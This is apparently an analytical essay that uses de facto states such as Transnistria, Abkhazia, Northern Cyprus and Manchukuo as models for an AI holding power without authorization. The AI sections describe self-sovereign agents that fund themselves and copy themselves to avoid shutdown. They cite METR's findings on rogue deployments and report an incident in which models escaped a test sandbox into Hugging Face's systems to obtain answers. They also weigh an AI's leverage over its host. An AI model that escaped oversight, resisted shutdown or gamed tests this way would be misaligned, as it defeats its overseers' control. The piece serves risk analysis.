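# De facto states and unrecognized authorities as models for an AI exercising power without recognition

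## What it means to hold power without recognition

A de facto state governs a territory and its people and seeks separation from a recognized state, but lacks general recognition. Transnistria, a strip of land along Moldova's border with Ukraine, has collected its own taxes, run its own courts and kept its own army since the early 1990s, but no member of the United Nations recognizes it as a state. Northern Cyprus declared independence in 1983, and only Turkey has recognized it. The political scientist Adrian Florea counted 34 de facto states between 1945 and 2011, according to *Citizens without states* (Tindall, 2023), a policy brief for the British think tank ODI. Scholars with stricter criteria find fewer.

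Some unrecognized authorities have provided most of what a state provides for decades. Their survival is something of a puzzle for much of mainstream international relations theory, which treats sovereignty as all or nothing. On that view, an unrecognized authority should be either a passing disorder or a front for somebody else, and early writers often described these places that way. Nina Caspersen's *Degrees of legitimacy* (2015) belongs to a later literature that rejects the all-or-nothing view because of these long-lasting cases. The remaining questions are how they manage to last and why some of them fail.

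AI researchers have begun to ask a similar question about whether an AI system could keep itself running, fund itself and exert influence without authorization from any person or state. Such systems have no history to consult, but there is a long history of human authorities that held power while most of the world denied their right to it.

### Recognition and effective control

Recognition is a state's formal acceptance of another entity as a state, or of a group as a state's government. Effective control is the ability to govern a territory or people, whatever the legal position. An authority can have either one without the other.

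For states, the usual starting point is the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists four criteria for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under the convention, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by others, a position lawyers call the declaratory view. On the opposing constitutive view, recognition is what makes a state. Both views have awkward results. Transnistria has a fair claim to meeting the first three Montevideo criteria and some claim to meeting the fourth, yet almost nobody considers it a state. On the constitutive view, Northern Cyprus is a state for Turkey but not for Greece. Tindall quotes the international lawyer James Crawford's remark that no satisfactory and generally accepted legal definition of statehood has existed for a long time. In practice, each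 government decides for itself, largely on political grounds. Sometimes governments agree to withhold recognition together, usually because of how an entity came into being (by invasion, for instance), which is called a non-recognition policy.

Recognizing a government is separate from recognizing a state. Nobody doubts that Afghanistan is a state, but there is disagreement about who represents it. Many governments avoid such disputes by saying that they recognize only states. The UN cannot, because someone has to occupy each member's seat. When two authorities claim the same seat, its Credentials Committee considers the claims under a 1950 General Assembly resolution, which refers to the purposes of the UN Charter and "the circumstances of each case". These criteria are broad, and a review of the disputes since 1945, cited by Tindall, found no clear principle behind the outcomes. Territorial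 control, democratic legitimacy and respect for human rights all counted, but their weight varied over time. A government can therefore be recognized without controlling its country, whether it lost control or never had it.

Nearly every case involves two other parties, a parent state and a patron state. The parent state is the recognized state that a de facto state has broken away from, as Moldova is for Transnistria. The patron state supplies an unrecognized authority with protection, money or access to the outside world, as Russia does for Transnistria and Turkey does for Northern Cyprus.

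### Florea's definition, and what falls outside it

In *De Facto States in International Politics (1945–2011)* (2014), Florea set out seven conditions, which he later used to study how long such entities last. A de facto state, on this definition,

1. belongs to a recognized country, or is under its administration, without being its colony;
2. seeks some degree of separation from that country, and has declared independence or otherwise shown that it wants it, for example by a referendum;
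3. has military control over at least part of a territory with a permanent population;
4. lacks the sanction of the country's government;
5. carries out at least the basic functions of government;
6. lacks international legal sovereignty;
7. has existed for at least 24 months.

Each condition excludes some cases. The fourth, for instance, excludes regions that govern themselves with the capital's consent, such as Iraqi Kurdistan since 2005, and the seventh excludes republics that were abandoned soon after they were proclaimed.

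Transnistria, Abkhazia, Northern Cyprus and Somaliland fit these conditions well, as did Nagorno-Karabakh until its collapse in 2023. Kosovo only partly meets the sixth, because around a hundred states had recognized it by 2023. The first two are hard to apply to Taiwan, because the government in Beijing has never ruled the island and the government in Taipei has never formally declared a separation from China. Rhodesia, where a white minority government broke with Britain in 1965, does not meet the first condition because it was legally a British colony. North Korea is a recognized state and a UN member, but it belongs in the comparison because of the methods it has used to trade under sanctions.

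Florea's list has no condition about who really makes the decisions, so it cannot by itself identify a puppet state, a nominally independent government whose main decisions are made by another power. Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-eastern China in 1932, and the Donetsk People's Republic, which Russian-backed forces proclaimed in eastern Ukraine in 2014, both had declarations of independence, ministries and territory. Writers disagree about where the line falls. Thomas de Waal, a writer on the Caucasus whose work Tindall summarizes, accepts only Abkhazia and Transnistria as de facto states among the unrecognized entities of the former Soviet Union. He excludes the Donetsk republic, South Ossetia and Nagorno-Karabakh partly because they had too little autonomy from their patrons. *Degrees of legitimacy* is more generous. It cites a two-part test for puppet states, foreign control and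 a lack of support from the great majority of the population, and Caspersen doubts that the longer-lived entities lack that support. She also thinks outsiders tend to exaggerate how much the patron controls. But she points out that reliable opinion data from these places is scarce, which makes the second part of the test hard to apply.

The remaining cases fail the second condition, since none of them wants to secede. The Taliban fought for the whole of Afghanistan. Tindall calls groups of this kind de facto authorities, to distinguish them from de facto states. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, entered parliament in 1992 and kept its own army. The Primeiro Comando da Capital, or PCC, is a criminal organization that began in the prisons of São Paulo and has no interest in founding a state. Rebel governance is what armed groups do when they run courts, taxes, policing and services while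 fighting the state. Criminal governance refers to rules that a criminal group enforces on people without seeking to replace the state. These categories overlap, and the literatures on rebel governance and de facto states both include the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, with some justification.

### What recognition brings

A recognized state can make treaties that bind the other side under international law. An unrecognized authority can also sign agreements, but its partners generally avoid calling them treaties. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lend to their members, and existing members decide who may join. Private money is also harder to find. Tindall attributes the low level of foreign investment in de facto states to expensive insurance, weak links to the world's financial system and legal uncertainty.

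Only states can bring a case against another state at the International Court of Justice. In national courts, recognition can decide who owns an asset. Two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank claimed gold held at the Bank of England. Nicolás Maduro actually ran the country, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British judges must follow their own government, which had recognized Juan Guaidó as president.

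A seat at the UN gives a state a vote and a platform. An applicant needs the Security Council's recommendation to join, and any of the five permanent members can block that recommendation indefinitely.

The most valuable benefit of recognition is probably protection against conquest. The UN Charter forbids members to use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Russia invaded Ukraine despite this ban, but the ban gives other governments a legal ground for arming the victim and punishing the attacker. A parent state that sends troops into a breakaway region, however, can say that it is restoring order at home. Some international lawyers argue that the ban also covers de facto regimes that have settled behind a ceasefire line, but it would be unwise for these regimes to rely on that argument, so they arm themselves. According to a World Bank estimate that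 Tindall cites, Somaliland spent an average of 51.1 percent of its budget on the security services between 2002 and 2011, which left less for schools and clinics.

### What an authority can have without it

Governments and international bodies still often deal with an unrecognized authority on practical matters, while explicitly denying that this implies recognition. This practice is known as engagement without recognition. Abkhazia and Somaliland both keep offices abroad that do much of the work of embassies. Aid agencies work in unrecognized territories because people there need help, and they have to negotiate with whoever controls the roads. The European Union tries to avoid the authorities and work with businesses and civic groups instead. De Waal regards this separation as a fiction, because those businesses and groups live under the rules of the government the EU is trying to avoid.

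De facto states also get money from emigrants, who send it home or invest it. Smuggling can fund a government too. *Degrees of legitimacy* gives an estimate that taxes and customs duties on smuggled goods made up about 85 percent of the Iraqi Kurdish government's revenue in the early years of the region's separation from Baghdad. Even parent states sometimes let a breakaway region's trucks and companies through.

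Bougainville, an island that fought to leave Papua New Guinea, had close to the least outside help an authority can survive on. Under complete international isolation, its people drew electricity from the rivers and made fuel from coconut oil. They held out, but thousands died for want of medical supplies, and the island never built an effective government. Caspersen concludes that an entity of this kind needs support from outside and willing support from within, because it has to raise an army and keep its people from leaving. These two needs can conflict. A government that relies heavily on a patron, for example, can lose its standing at home.

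### An AI without a sponsor

An autonomous AI pursues goals and obtains its own resources without a human directing or sustaining it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea more exactly, as a self-sovereign agent with four properties. Operational independence means it can carry out tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough money and computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behavior, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

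All four properties concern control rather than legal standing, so the definition closely resembles effective control. But an agent could have all four and govern nobody, because the definition covers an AI's control over its own existence, not power over other people.

Qu and colleagues arrange the properties in four levels. An agent at the first level stops when its sponsor closes the account. An agent at the second pays its own running costs, but its host, the person, company or state that controls its hardware, can still switch it off however much money the agent has. An agent at the third level survives the loss of any one host, and an agent at the fourth also adapts. In April 2026, they called such agents a near-term possibility and named several obstacles: small errors build up over long tasks, agents that modify themselves tend to break what used to work, and there was little evidence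 that any agent could support itself for long.

Part of that evidence has already aged. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes as the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 percent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, who takes the figure from Anthropic's own comparisons. The index does not measure profit, and an agent that can finish a project still has to find the client, get paid and cover its costs. Nor does a high score amount to holding down a job. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its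 own staff's work, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among them, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The best public evidence on persistence comes from the evaluation group METR, which four leading AI companies allowed to examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. So present systems have a good deal of the first property and a growing share of the second. Persistence, the third, was weak in early 2026, but that may have changed before the end of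 the year.

The subject became less hypothetical in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its models broke out of the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end, and reports no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The episode is strong evidence of operational independence but much weaker evidence of anything else on the list, because the models were seeking test answers rather than a way to support themselves, and OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and deactivate the prototype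 mainly responsible.

### What the comparison can show

METR sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and the same division is useful here. For means and opportunity, one can draw a list of conditions from historical cases and check whether an AI meets them. If Transnistria has lasted because a patron pays for its gas and keeps soldiers on its soil, one can ask why the patron was willing and whether anyone would have a similar reason to shelter an AI. If a strategy depended on a population that would fight, an AI without a population would have to find a substitute or do without that strategy.

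De facto states are no guide to an AI's motives. People founded them because they feared a neighbor, wanted their own country or hoped to make money, and the number of such states founded between 1945 and 2011 is no basis for estimating how often an AI would try to escape human authority. That depends on how developers train AI systems and what goals those systems turn out to have, which researchers need to study through experiments on the systems.

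Even conclusions about means are hard to draw, because the cases are few and differ in many ways at once, so it is seldom certain which condition produced an outcome. And an AI that can copy itself, which no government has been able to do, may not need a condition that every human authority needed.

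## Transnistria, Abkhazia and Northern Cyprus: living on a patron state

Transnistria, Abkhazia and Northern Cyprus have each lasted for more than thirty years under the protection of a larger state's army. Transnistria and Abkhazia broke away from Moldova and Georgia in the wars that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Russia protects both. Northern Cyprus exists because Turkey invaded the island in 1974, after Greece's military government backed a coup there, and has kept troops on the island ever since. Caspersen and Gueudet (2024) write in *‘No longer what you used to be’* that nearly all breakaway territories owe their survival to a patron, usually a neighboring state.

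Besides soldiers and money, patrons supply consular help, telephone lines, banking and transport. Northern Cyprus uses the Turkish lira, its mail travels through the Turkish port of Mersin, and flights to its airport have to land in Turkey first. Abkhazia uses the ruble. About 220,000 of Transnistria's 300,000 to 350,000 inhabitants hold Russian passports, according to Novinite's *Gas Supplies Resume in Transnistria After Month-Long Crisis, But Uncertainty Remain*. A passport from a recognized state lets its holder travel, and it also lets the patron claim to be protecting its own citizens if it wants to intervene.

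The benefits to the patron vary more. Turkey gets a garrison in Northern Cyprus, some 70 kilometers from its own coast, and a government there that supports its claims in the eastern Mediterranean. Russia gets a way to pressure Moldova and Georgia, which have both tried to move away from its influence.

### The terms of the exchange

Caspersen and Gueudet compare the arrangement to a contract and take its four features from older work on patrons and clients. Reciprocity means that both sides benefit and expect to keep benefiting. Asymmetry means that the de facto state has more to lose. It may not survive without its patron's support, whereas the patron can weigh that support against other interests, such as getting sanctions lifted. Compliance means that the client willingly gives up some freedom of action because it expects the benefits to be worth it. Affectivity is a loyalty that develops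 between the two, sometimes from shared ethnicity, and makes the relationship more stable. Turkish Cypriots have an ethnic tie to Turkey. The Abkhaz, a small people with their own language, have none to Russia, which helps to explain what happened in Abkhazia in 2024.

A crisis begins when the patron changes the terms of its support. At worst it abandons the client. Serbia's withdrawal of support is one of the usual explanations for the fall of the Serb republic in Croatia in 1995. More commonly the patron reduces its money or military protection. It can also threaten cuts to force the client to compromise, typically by accepting a peace settlement that falls short of independence.

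The client then has three options. It can look for another patron, or at least appear to, since a believable threat to leave gives it leverage. Caspersen and Gueudet cite earlier research which found that Transnistria had some success in pretending to look for another patron when Russian support fell. The client can also bypass the patron's government and appeal to politicians, officers and voters in the patron state. Or it can make obedience harder to enforce, by finding other income or by using the offices and police it controls to obstruct the patron's orders.

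After 1995, Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia, tried three ways of resisting its patron, Serbia. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had negotiated the Dayton peace agreement on the entity's behalf and returned it to Bosnia against its leaders' wishes. The entity's foreign ministry tried to build up its offices in Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, but ran so short of money that the minister asked local companies for donations. It also studied the Serbian opposition as a possible ally, but nothing came of this because the opposition was divided and Milošević's rule was autocratic. Obstruction had more effect. The peace agreement gave several Serb-held districts of Sarajevo to the other Bosnian entity, and local officials sabotaged the transfer by alarming residents and organizing their departure. But when Radovan Karadžić, the leader of Republika Srpska, openly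 attacked Milošević in April 1996, Milošević soon had him replaced.

Republika Srpska did become more independent of Serbia in the following years. Caspersen and Gueudet attribute this mainly to Milošević's decline and the arrival of international aid, so the client's tactics were probably only part of the cause. Their second case, Nagorno-Karabakh, had a large diaspora to draw on, and in 1998 its leaders helped bring down an Armenian president who was ready to consider a settlement they had refused. It still depended on Armenia, which was later unable to protect it. Caspersen and Gueudet conclude that a de facto state, unlike a small recognized state, usually faces a monopoly, because no one else offers what its patron does. Two cases are a narrow basis for this conclusion, and in both the patron was a fairly weak state with close ethnic ties to its client. Russia is a much stronger patron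 than Serbia or Armenia, so Transnistria and Abkhazia are harder tests of how much a client can do.

### Transnistria's free gas

For some twenty years Transnistria did not pay for its Russian gas, and Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, never demanded payment. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, puts the accumulated debt at $11.1 billion. The authorities sold some of the gas to households and firms, and the proceeds went into the budget and helped to cover the deficit, as the Warsaw think tank OSW explains in *Transnistrian gas crisis as Moscow’s political tool* (2025). The rest fuelled local factories and the power plant at Dnestrovsc, owned by the Russian company Inter RAO. Cheap gas and electricity let the steelworks at Rîbnița and the textile maker Tirotex export at prices they could not otherwise have offered.

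The power plant also supplied as much as 80 percent of the electricity used in the rest of Moldova. Moldova was therefore one of Transnistria's best customers, and its payments helped to keep the separatist economy going. Successive Moldovan governments put up with this because the electricity was cheap.

The arrangement depended on a pipeline through Ukraine. When the transit contract ran out at the end of 2024, Kyiv refused to renew it, and deliveries stopped on 1 January 2025. Gazprom could have sent the gas through Turkey and the Balkans, but according to OSW's *Moldova* (2025), it refused to unless Moldova paid an alleged debt of $709 million, which an independent audit commissioned by the Moldovan government had put at $8.6 million. Heating plants shut down, and schools and hospitals lost heating. The power plant switched to coal, with about 50 days' supply, and by 7 January the grid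 operator was cutting electricity for eight hours a day. Nearly all the large factories closed. About 1,500 apartment buildings had no heating or hot water and 72,000 houses had no gas, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moldova’s Russian-controlled Transnistria receives gas supplies from EU as Russian deliveries halt* (2025).

Moscow's reasons for doing this to its own client are unclear. OSW thinks it wanted to hurt the pro-European government in Chișinău before the 2025 elections by raising electricity prices and causing a humanitarian crisis on Moldovan soil. Electricity prices in the rest of Moldova did rise by about 75 percent. If the aim was to hurt the government at the polls, it failed, because the governing party kept its majority in September. The plan was also risky. In the first weeks of the crisis, Solovyov (2025), in *Transnistria’s Energy Crisis Could Backfire on Moscow*, warned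 that Russia could lose its remaining influence if Ukraine came to the territory's aid instead. On either reading, the client's comfort was a low priority for Moscow, as the idea of asymmetry would predict.

Vadim Krasnoselsky, the Transnistrian leader, went to Moscow in January to ask for help. Meanwhile, gas began to flow again on 1 February, partly on loan from Moldova and partly paid for by the European Union through a €30 million emergency package. The EU offered €60 million more. According to The Moscow Times' *Transnistria Rejects EU Energy Aid Over ‘Russian Blackmail,’ Moldova Says* (2025), the conditions were steps on fundamental freedoms and human rights and a gradual increase in consumer energy prices. The Transnistrian authorities refused the offer.

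Moldova's prime minister at the time, Dorin Recean, blamed Russian pressure, an explanation that was convenient for him but plausible. OSW gives another reason for Tiraspol's earlier refusals of Moldovan offers. The Transnistrian government and its ally Sheriff, a conglomerate that effectively controls the territory, expected Moscow to restore free gas eventually. The EU was a possible alternative patron, and its terms would have kept people warm, but they threatened how the territory's rulers governed and how its factories made money. Caspersen and Gueudet note that local leaders have less room to act when their own political survival depends on the patron's resources, as it does in Transnistria.

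The Hungarian company MET has delivered replacement gas to the Moldovan border since February 2025. JNX General Trading, a company registered in Dubai, made the first payments, and other Dubai intermediaries have since replaced it. According to Babel's *Transnistria will purchase gas from Hungary using a loan from Russia*, Krasnoselsky attributed the funding to a Russian loan, but Tiraspol has also described it as humanitarian aid. OSW links the Dubai companies to Moscow. So Russia is still the patron, but it pays the market price. By the spring of 2026 it was paying for only 10 to 14 days of gas at a time, according to Radio Moldova's *Opaque gas scheme faces 2026 end*.

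The economy shrank along with the gas supply. Even with prompt payment, the territory received about 3 million cubic meters a day in 2025, down from 5.7 million before the cut-off. Tiraspol estimates that output fell by nearly 18 percent in 2025, as Ernst (2026) reports in *Moldova’s separatist Transnistria faces second year of economic collapse*. Goods exports for the year came to $224 million. Some 25,000 residents earn more than that, at least $240 million a year, by working in the rest of Moldova, according to a study described by Munteanu (2026) in *Locuitorii regiunii transnistrene câștigă pe malul drept mai mult decât obține regiunea*.

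Shortages have become regular. In October 2025 a change of paying agent interrupted supplies for two weeks, and in November deliveries fell to about two-thirds of the usual volume. A year later, between 13 and 20 November 2026, deliveries again dropped by about a third and the power plant burned coal, as PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* (2026) reports, citing the Moldovan energy regulator for the size of the drop. According to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, a Transnistrian minister said on 23 November that supply was back to normal and blamed EU sanctions for two years of uncertainty. Four days later the plant was burning coal again, and nobody had given an official explanation.

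### Russian troops and European customers

While Russia's support was shrinking, the territory's trade had already moved west. Moldova signed an association agreement with the EU in 2014, and in December 2015 the two sides extended the agreement's free-trade area to all of Moldova, including Transnistria. Transnistrian firms could sell to the EU without tariffs if they cleared their goods through Moldovan customs. Because they did not have to renounce anything, this was a particularly effective form of engagement without recognition.

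The EU took 49 percent of the region's exports in 2019 and 83 percent at the peak. Sources disagree about when the peak came, although their figures all trace back to Moldova's Bureau for Reintegration Policies. IPN's *Transnistrian region’s exports to EU reach 83% of its total exports* gives 83 percent for 2024, while Moldova Live's *Transnistria* gives it for 2023 and puts 2024 at around 75. The share was 71 percent in 2025 and 76.9 percent in the first half of 2026, as Moldpres' *European Union remains main destination for goods exports* reports. Russia's share fell from 14 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2024. Total exports have become much smaller, and the EU's share rose partly because Russia's free gas in effect subsidized goods for European customers.

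Russian soldiers have been in Transnistria since the early 1990s. They still make it very dangerous for Moldova to retake the territory by force, but their presence no longer gives Russia control of the supply lines. Ukraine closed its side of the border in 2022, so the garrison and the population depend on what Moldova lets through, including the gas that Russia pays for. Valeriu Chiveri, the Moldovan deputy prime minister for reintegration, said in February 2026 that the region's economic and social situation depended completely on Chișinău, according to the Government of Moldova's *Buletin de Politică Externă* (2026).

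Moldova has used this position gradually. Since January 2024 Transnistrian companies have paid it customs duties, at 0.4 percent of the value of exports and 0.1 percent of imports. The rates are low, but the press in Tiraspol called them "economic genocide". In September 2026 Moldova also introduced a 20 percent value-added tax and excise on alcohol, tobacco and luxury goods entering the region, as PRO TV Chișinău's *Regiunea transnistreană, tot mai dependentă de UE* (2026) reports.

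Moldova could also turn off the gas. In PRO TV Chișinău's *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă regiunea transnistreană ar rămâne fără gaze?* (2026), Victor Parlicov, a former Moldovan energy minister, explained why it does not. Several hundred thousand people would lose heat and power, many would cross the river into the rest of Moldova, and the world would hold Moldova responsible. The pipes would also be very hard to repressurize afterward. The regulator instead ordered the national gas company to build up a reserve of almost 136 million cubic meters for the territory for the winter. Transnistria therefore has some protection that does not come from Russia, because Moldova regards its residents as Moldovan citizens and cannot easily let them freeze.

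Ghincea and Pleșca (2026), in *Dismantling Transnistria's Self-Declared Statehood*, argue that military, economic and energy shocks are steadily undermining the territory's viability. They may be right, though people have expected its collapse before. Caspersen and Gueudet found that outside support loosened the patron's hold on Republika Srpska, but another source of income did not, by itself, make Transnistria more independent of its patron. Most of Transnistria's export trade was with the EU by 2021, yet it was still refusing European aid in 2025. Its customers paid for steel and textiles, but none of them offered to defend the territory or keep its rulers in office.

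### Abkhazia says no to Moscow

Russia recognized Abkhazia in 2008, after its war with Georgia, and only a few other states have followed. Russia guards the border with Georgia, funds a large part of the budget and sends most of the tourists. Yet the Abkhaz have always kept Russians from buying homes in Abkhazia. The Abkhaz are barely half of the population, and many fear that an open property market would make them a small minority on the coast.

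In 2024 Moscow tried to change this. It wanted laws and agreements that would open Abkhazia's economy to Russian business, but the Abkhaz authorities were slow to deliver them. From September Russia suspended payments that topped up the salaries of teachers, doctors and other public employees, and moved to charge commercial rates for electricity. At the end of October the two governments signed an investment agreement that gave large Russian investors tax and customs privileges. Caspersen and Gueudet's categories overlap here, because Russia reduced its support to force a concession, although the concession concerned property and business rather than a peace settlement.

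On 15 November, when parliament was due to ratify the agreement, protesters broke through the fence around the government complex in Sukhumi and occupied it. President Aslan Bzhania resigned four days later, and on 3 December parliament rejected the agreement. This was a clear defeat for Moscow. The protesters, rather than the authorities, had used the third of the client's options by making compliance too difficult for their own government to deliver.

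Abkhazia's habit of protest, which had already forced out presidents in 2014 and 2020, helped the crowd succeed. Transnistria, where one company dominates business and politics, has no such tradition, which may be why the much harsher cut-off of January 2025 produced no revolt there. The patron's pressure on Abkhazia's government was not enough, because the government could not make the public accept its decisions.

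Opposition leaders insisted that they had nothing against Russia and objected only to the agreement. They had little choice but to stay on good terms with Russia, since Abkhazia's only other neighbor is Georgia, which claims the territory. In December, the reservoir of the Enguri hydroelectric plant, which Abkhazia shares with Georgia, ran low, and the authorities rationed electricity to a few hours a day until Russia sent more as humanitarian aid. Moscow then backed Badra Gunba, the acting president, who won the run-off on 1 March 2025 with about 55 percent of the vote. Russian payments resumed, and in May so did regular flights from Russia to Sukhumi, after a break of over thirty years.

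Abkhazia could block a particular demand, even one Russia cared about, but it could not change the relationship that had produced it. Moscow was again content with the next president, and Russia could make the same demands later, in smaller pieces.

### Northern Cyprus and the closed market

Turkey keeps a garrison in Northern Cyprus that most estimates put at 30,000 or more, for a population of a few hundred thousand. It also covers much of the budget deficit and, since 2015, has supplied fresh water through an undersea pipeline. The money comes with conditions, which the two governments write into economic protocols. These ties have not prevented quarrels over who decides. In 2011 tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots marched against the austerity that one of the protocols required.

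The comparison with Transnistria is most useful on trade. Northern Cyprus used to sell citrus fruit and other produce to Britain under certificates issued by its own officials. In 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could not accept these certificates, and most of that trade ended. When Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, a protocol to the accession treaty suspended EU law in the north until reunification. That same spring, 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots had voted for a United Nations plan to reunite the island, and 76 percent of Greek Cypriots had voted against it. The European Commission proposed direct trade with the north to reward the Turkish Cypriots' vote. The Republic of Cyprus, by then a member state, objected, and the EU never adopted the proposal.

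The remaining trade route runs across the Green Line, the ceasefire line that divides the island. A 2004 EU regulation allows goods produced in the north to cross it and enter the EU market from the south. The Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce, a private body, issues the papers in place of the north's government. For most of its history, this trade was worth only a few million euros a year. Transnistria did far better with a similar arrangement because its parent state wanted the trade to happen. Cyprus has had much less interest in making the north prosperous, so Northern Cyprus depends even more on Turkey. A parent state that blocks its breakaway region's other contacts strengthens the patron's monopoly.

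Turkey has pushed Northern Cyprus both toward reunification and away from it. In 2004 it supported the UN reunification plan against the wishes of Rauf Denktaş, the veteran Turkish Cypriot leader, much as Serbia had imposed a settlement on Republika Srpska. By 2020 Turkey had turned against reunification and favored two separate states, as did Ersin Tatar, who became president that year. But in October 2025 Tufan Erhürman, who supports a federation with the south, beat Tatar by about 63 percent to 36. Devlet Bahçeli, an ally of the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called on the north's parliament to reject the result and join Turkey.

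Erdoğan congratulated the winner instead. Erhürman had promised to consult Turkey on foreign policy. He made his first official visit to Ankara in November, and Erdoğan repeated there that two states were the most realistic solution. A week later Erhürman met the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, but formal negotiations, which had collapsed in 2017, did not resume that winter. Turkish Cypriots can evidently elect a leader Turkey did not want, but they cannot agree to a settlement without Turkey, because any settlement must deal with its troops and guarantees.

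### The patron's paradox

A de facto state survives on its patron's support, but Caspersen and Gueudet observe that too much compliance in return can make it look like a puppet. The European Court of Human Rights has also held Turkey responsible for violations in Northern Cyprus and Russia for violations in Transnistria. The more visibly the patron pays for and protects its client, the easier it is for everyone else to deal with the patron and ignore the client. The client then has fewer other contacts and depends on the patron even more.

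A client state probably can't escape its isolation through good behavior. The Abkhaz revolt of 2024 was a very public show of independence from Moscow, but it brought no new recognition. Northern Cyprus voted for reunification in 2004 and is still waiting for direct trade. Other governments withheld recognition mostly because they objected to how these entities had come into being or did not want to offend Georgia or Cyprus, not because they doubted that local people had their own views.

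### An AI and its host

For an AI, the nearest thing to a patron is its host, which supplies chips, electricity and legal cover in return for useful work. But a host would have far more power over an AI than the patrons in these cases had over their clients. Moscow could cut off Transnistria's gas and Milošević could have Karadžić replaced, but neither could read or rewrite a client's mind. A host can copy an AI, inspect it, retrain it so that it no longer objects, or delete it, so the AI's threat to obstruct its host would be weak. An AI with several willing hosts would have more leverage, though each host would have the same powers over its own copy.

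The 2025 protests over GPT-4o are a small example of an appeal to the patron's audience. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who had become attached to the model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI again announced that it would retire GPT-4o, noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. A second campaign and a petition did not change the decision, and the model left ChatGPT on 13 February. The users acted on their own, with no sign that the model organized them. Their first protest kept it available for about six more months, while keeping it cost the company little.

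## Manchukuo and the Donetsk People's Republic: governments that front for another power

Manchukuo, Japan's client in north-eastern China, and the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR), which Russia annexed in 2022, both allowed a larger power to take territory while denying that it had done so. Manchukuo is the clearer case of a government fronting for another power, because its legislature never met and Japanese officials ran its ministries. It could not have refused Japan the way the Abkhaz parliament refused Russia in 2024, when it rejected an agreement that Russia wanted.

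### How Japan ran Manchukuo

The Kwantung Army, which guarded Japan's railway zone in Manchuria, seized the city of Mukden on the night of 18 September 1931. Its pretext was an explosion on the line that Japanese officers had planned. The fullest account of what followed comes from the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo after 1945. Two colonels, Itagaki Seishirō and Doihara Kenji, chose Puyi, who had lost the Chinese throne as a child, to head a new state. They planned to present his return as a response to popular demand in which Japan had no part. In November 1931 Doihara organized a riot in Tientsin, where Puyi lived, and during the disorder took him away by car and boat under armed guard. A few days later the war minister in Tokyo asked the army to keep Puyi out of politics for a while, because his sudden appearance would arouse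 suspicion at the League of Nations.

Puyi became regent of Manchukuo in March 1932 and emperor two years later. His ministers were mostly Chinese, but each had a Japanese vice-minister. The vice-ministers met every Tuesday to settle policy and approve decrees. The Japanese director of the General Affairs Board, which controlled the ministries' staff, accounts and supplies, chaired the meeting, and an officer of the Kwantung Army's general staff attended. The board then issued the decrees as acts of the Manchukuo government. The constitution did not mention this meeting. One month after the state's founding, more than 200 Japanese held office in the central government, not counting the war ministry and the armed forces.

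In a secret letter to the army's commander, dated the day after his own inauguration, Puyi agreed that Japan would defend Manchukuo at Manchukuo's expense and control its railways, and that the commander could appoint and dismiss Japanese officials at will. From August 1932 the commander was also Japan's ambassador to the government whose senior staff he chose. Japan's South Manchuria Railway Company, which already ran the main line and the coal mines at Fushun, took over the state railways in 1933. The army therefore did not have to rely on Manchukuo's officials to move troops or coal.

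Puyi told the tribunal that he had acted under duress. He was then a Soviet prisoner who feared a treason trial in China, and he later admitted in his memoirs that he had lied to protect himself. He had wanted a throne, and only Japan was offering one. According to the judgment, he seemed willing once he heard that the Japanese imperial household favored his restoration.

It is also unclear whether he was at first fronting for the Japanese government or only for its army. In September 1931 the cabinet in Tokyo resolved to keep the fighting from spreading, and the army ignored it. The cabinet approved a policy of helping Manchukuo only on 12 March 1932, when the state already existed. Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi still opposed recognizing it, and naval officers murdered him in May. His successors recognized Manchukuo in September. The army had used the new state both to deceive foreign governments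 and to force its own government to accept what it had done.

### The Lytton Commission and the Stimson doctrine

In the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, Japan had promised to respect China's independence and territory. That promise made it difficult to recognize Manchukuo, as Okada, a member of Japan's Privy Council, pointed out when the council debated the question. He said the Americans might accept a Manchukuo that had become independent by the free will of its people, but not one that Japan had helped to create and was sustaining. Much therefore depended on what the people of Manchuria wanted, and the League of Nations had already sent a commission under Britain's Earl of Lytton to investigate.

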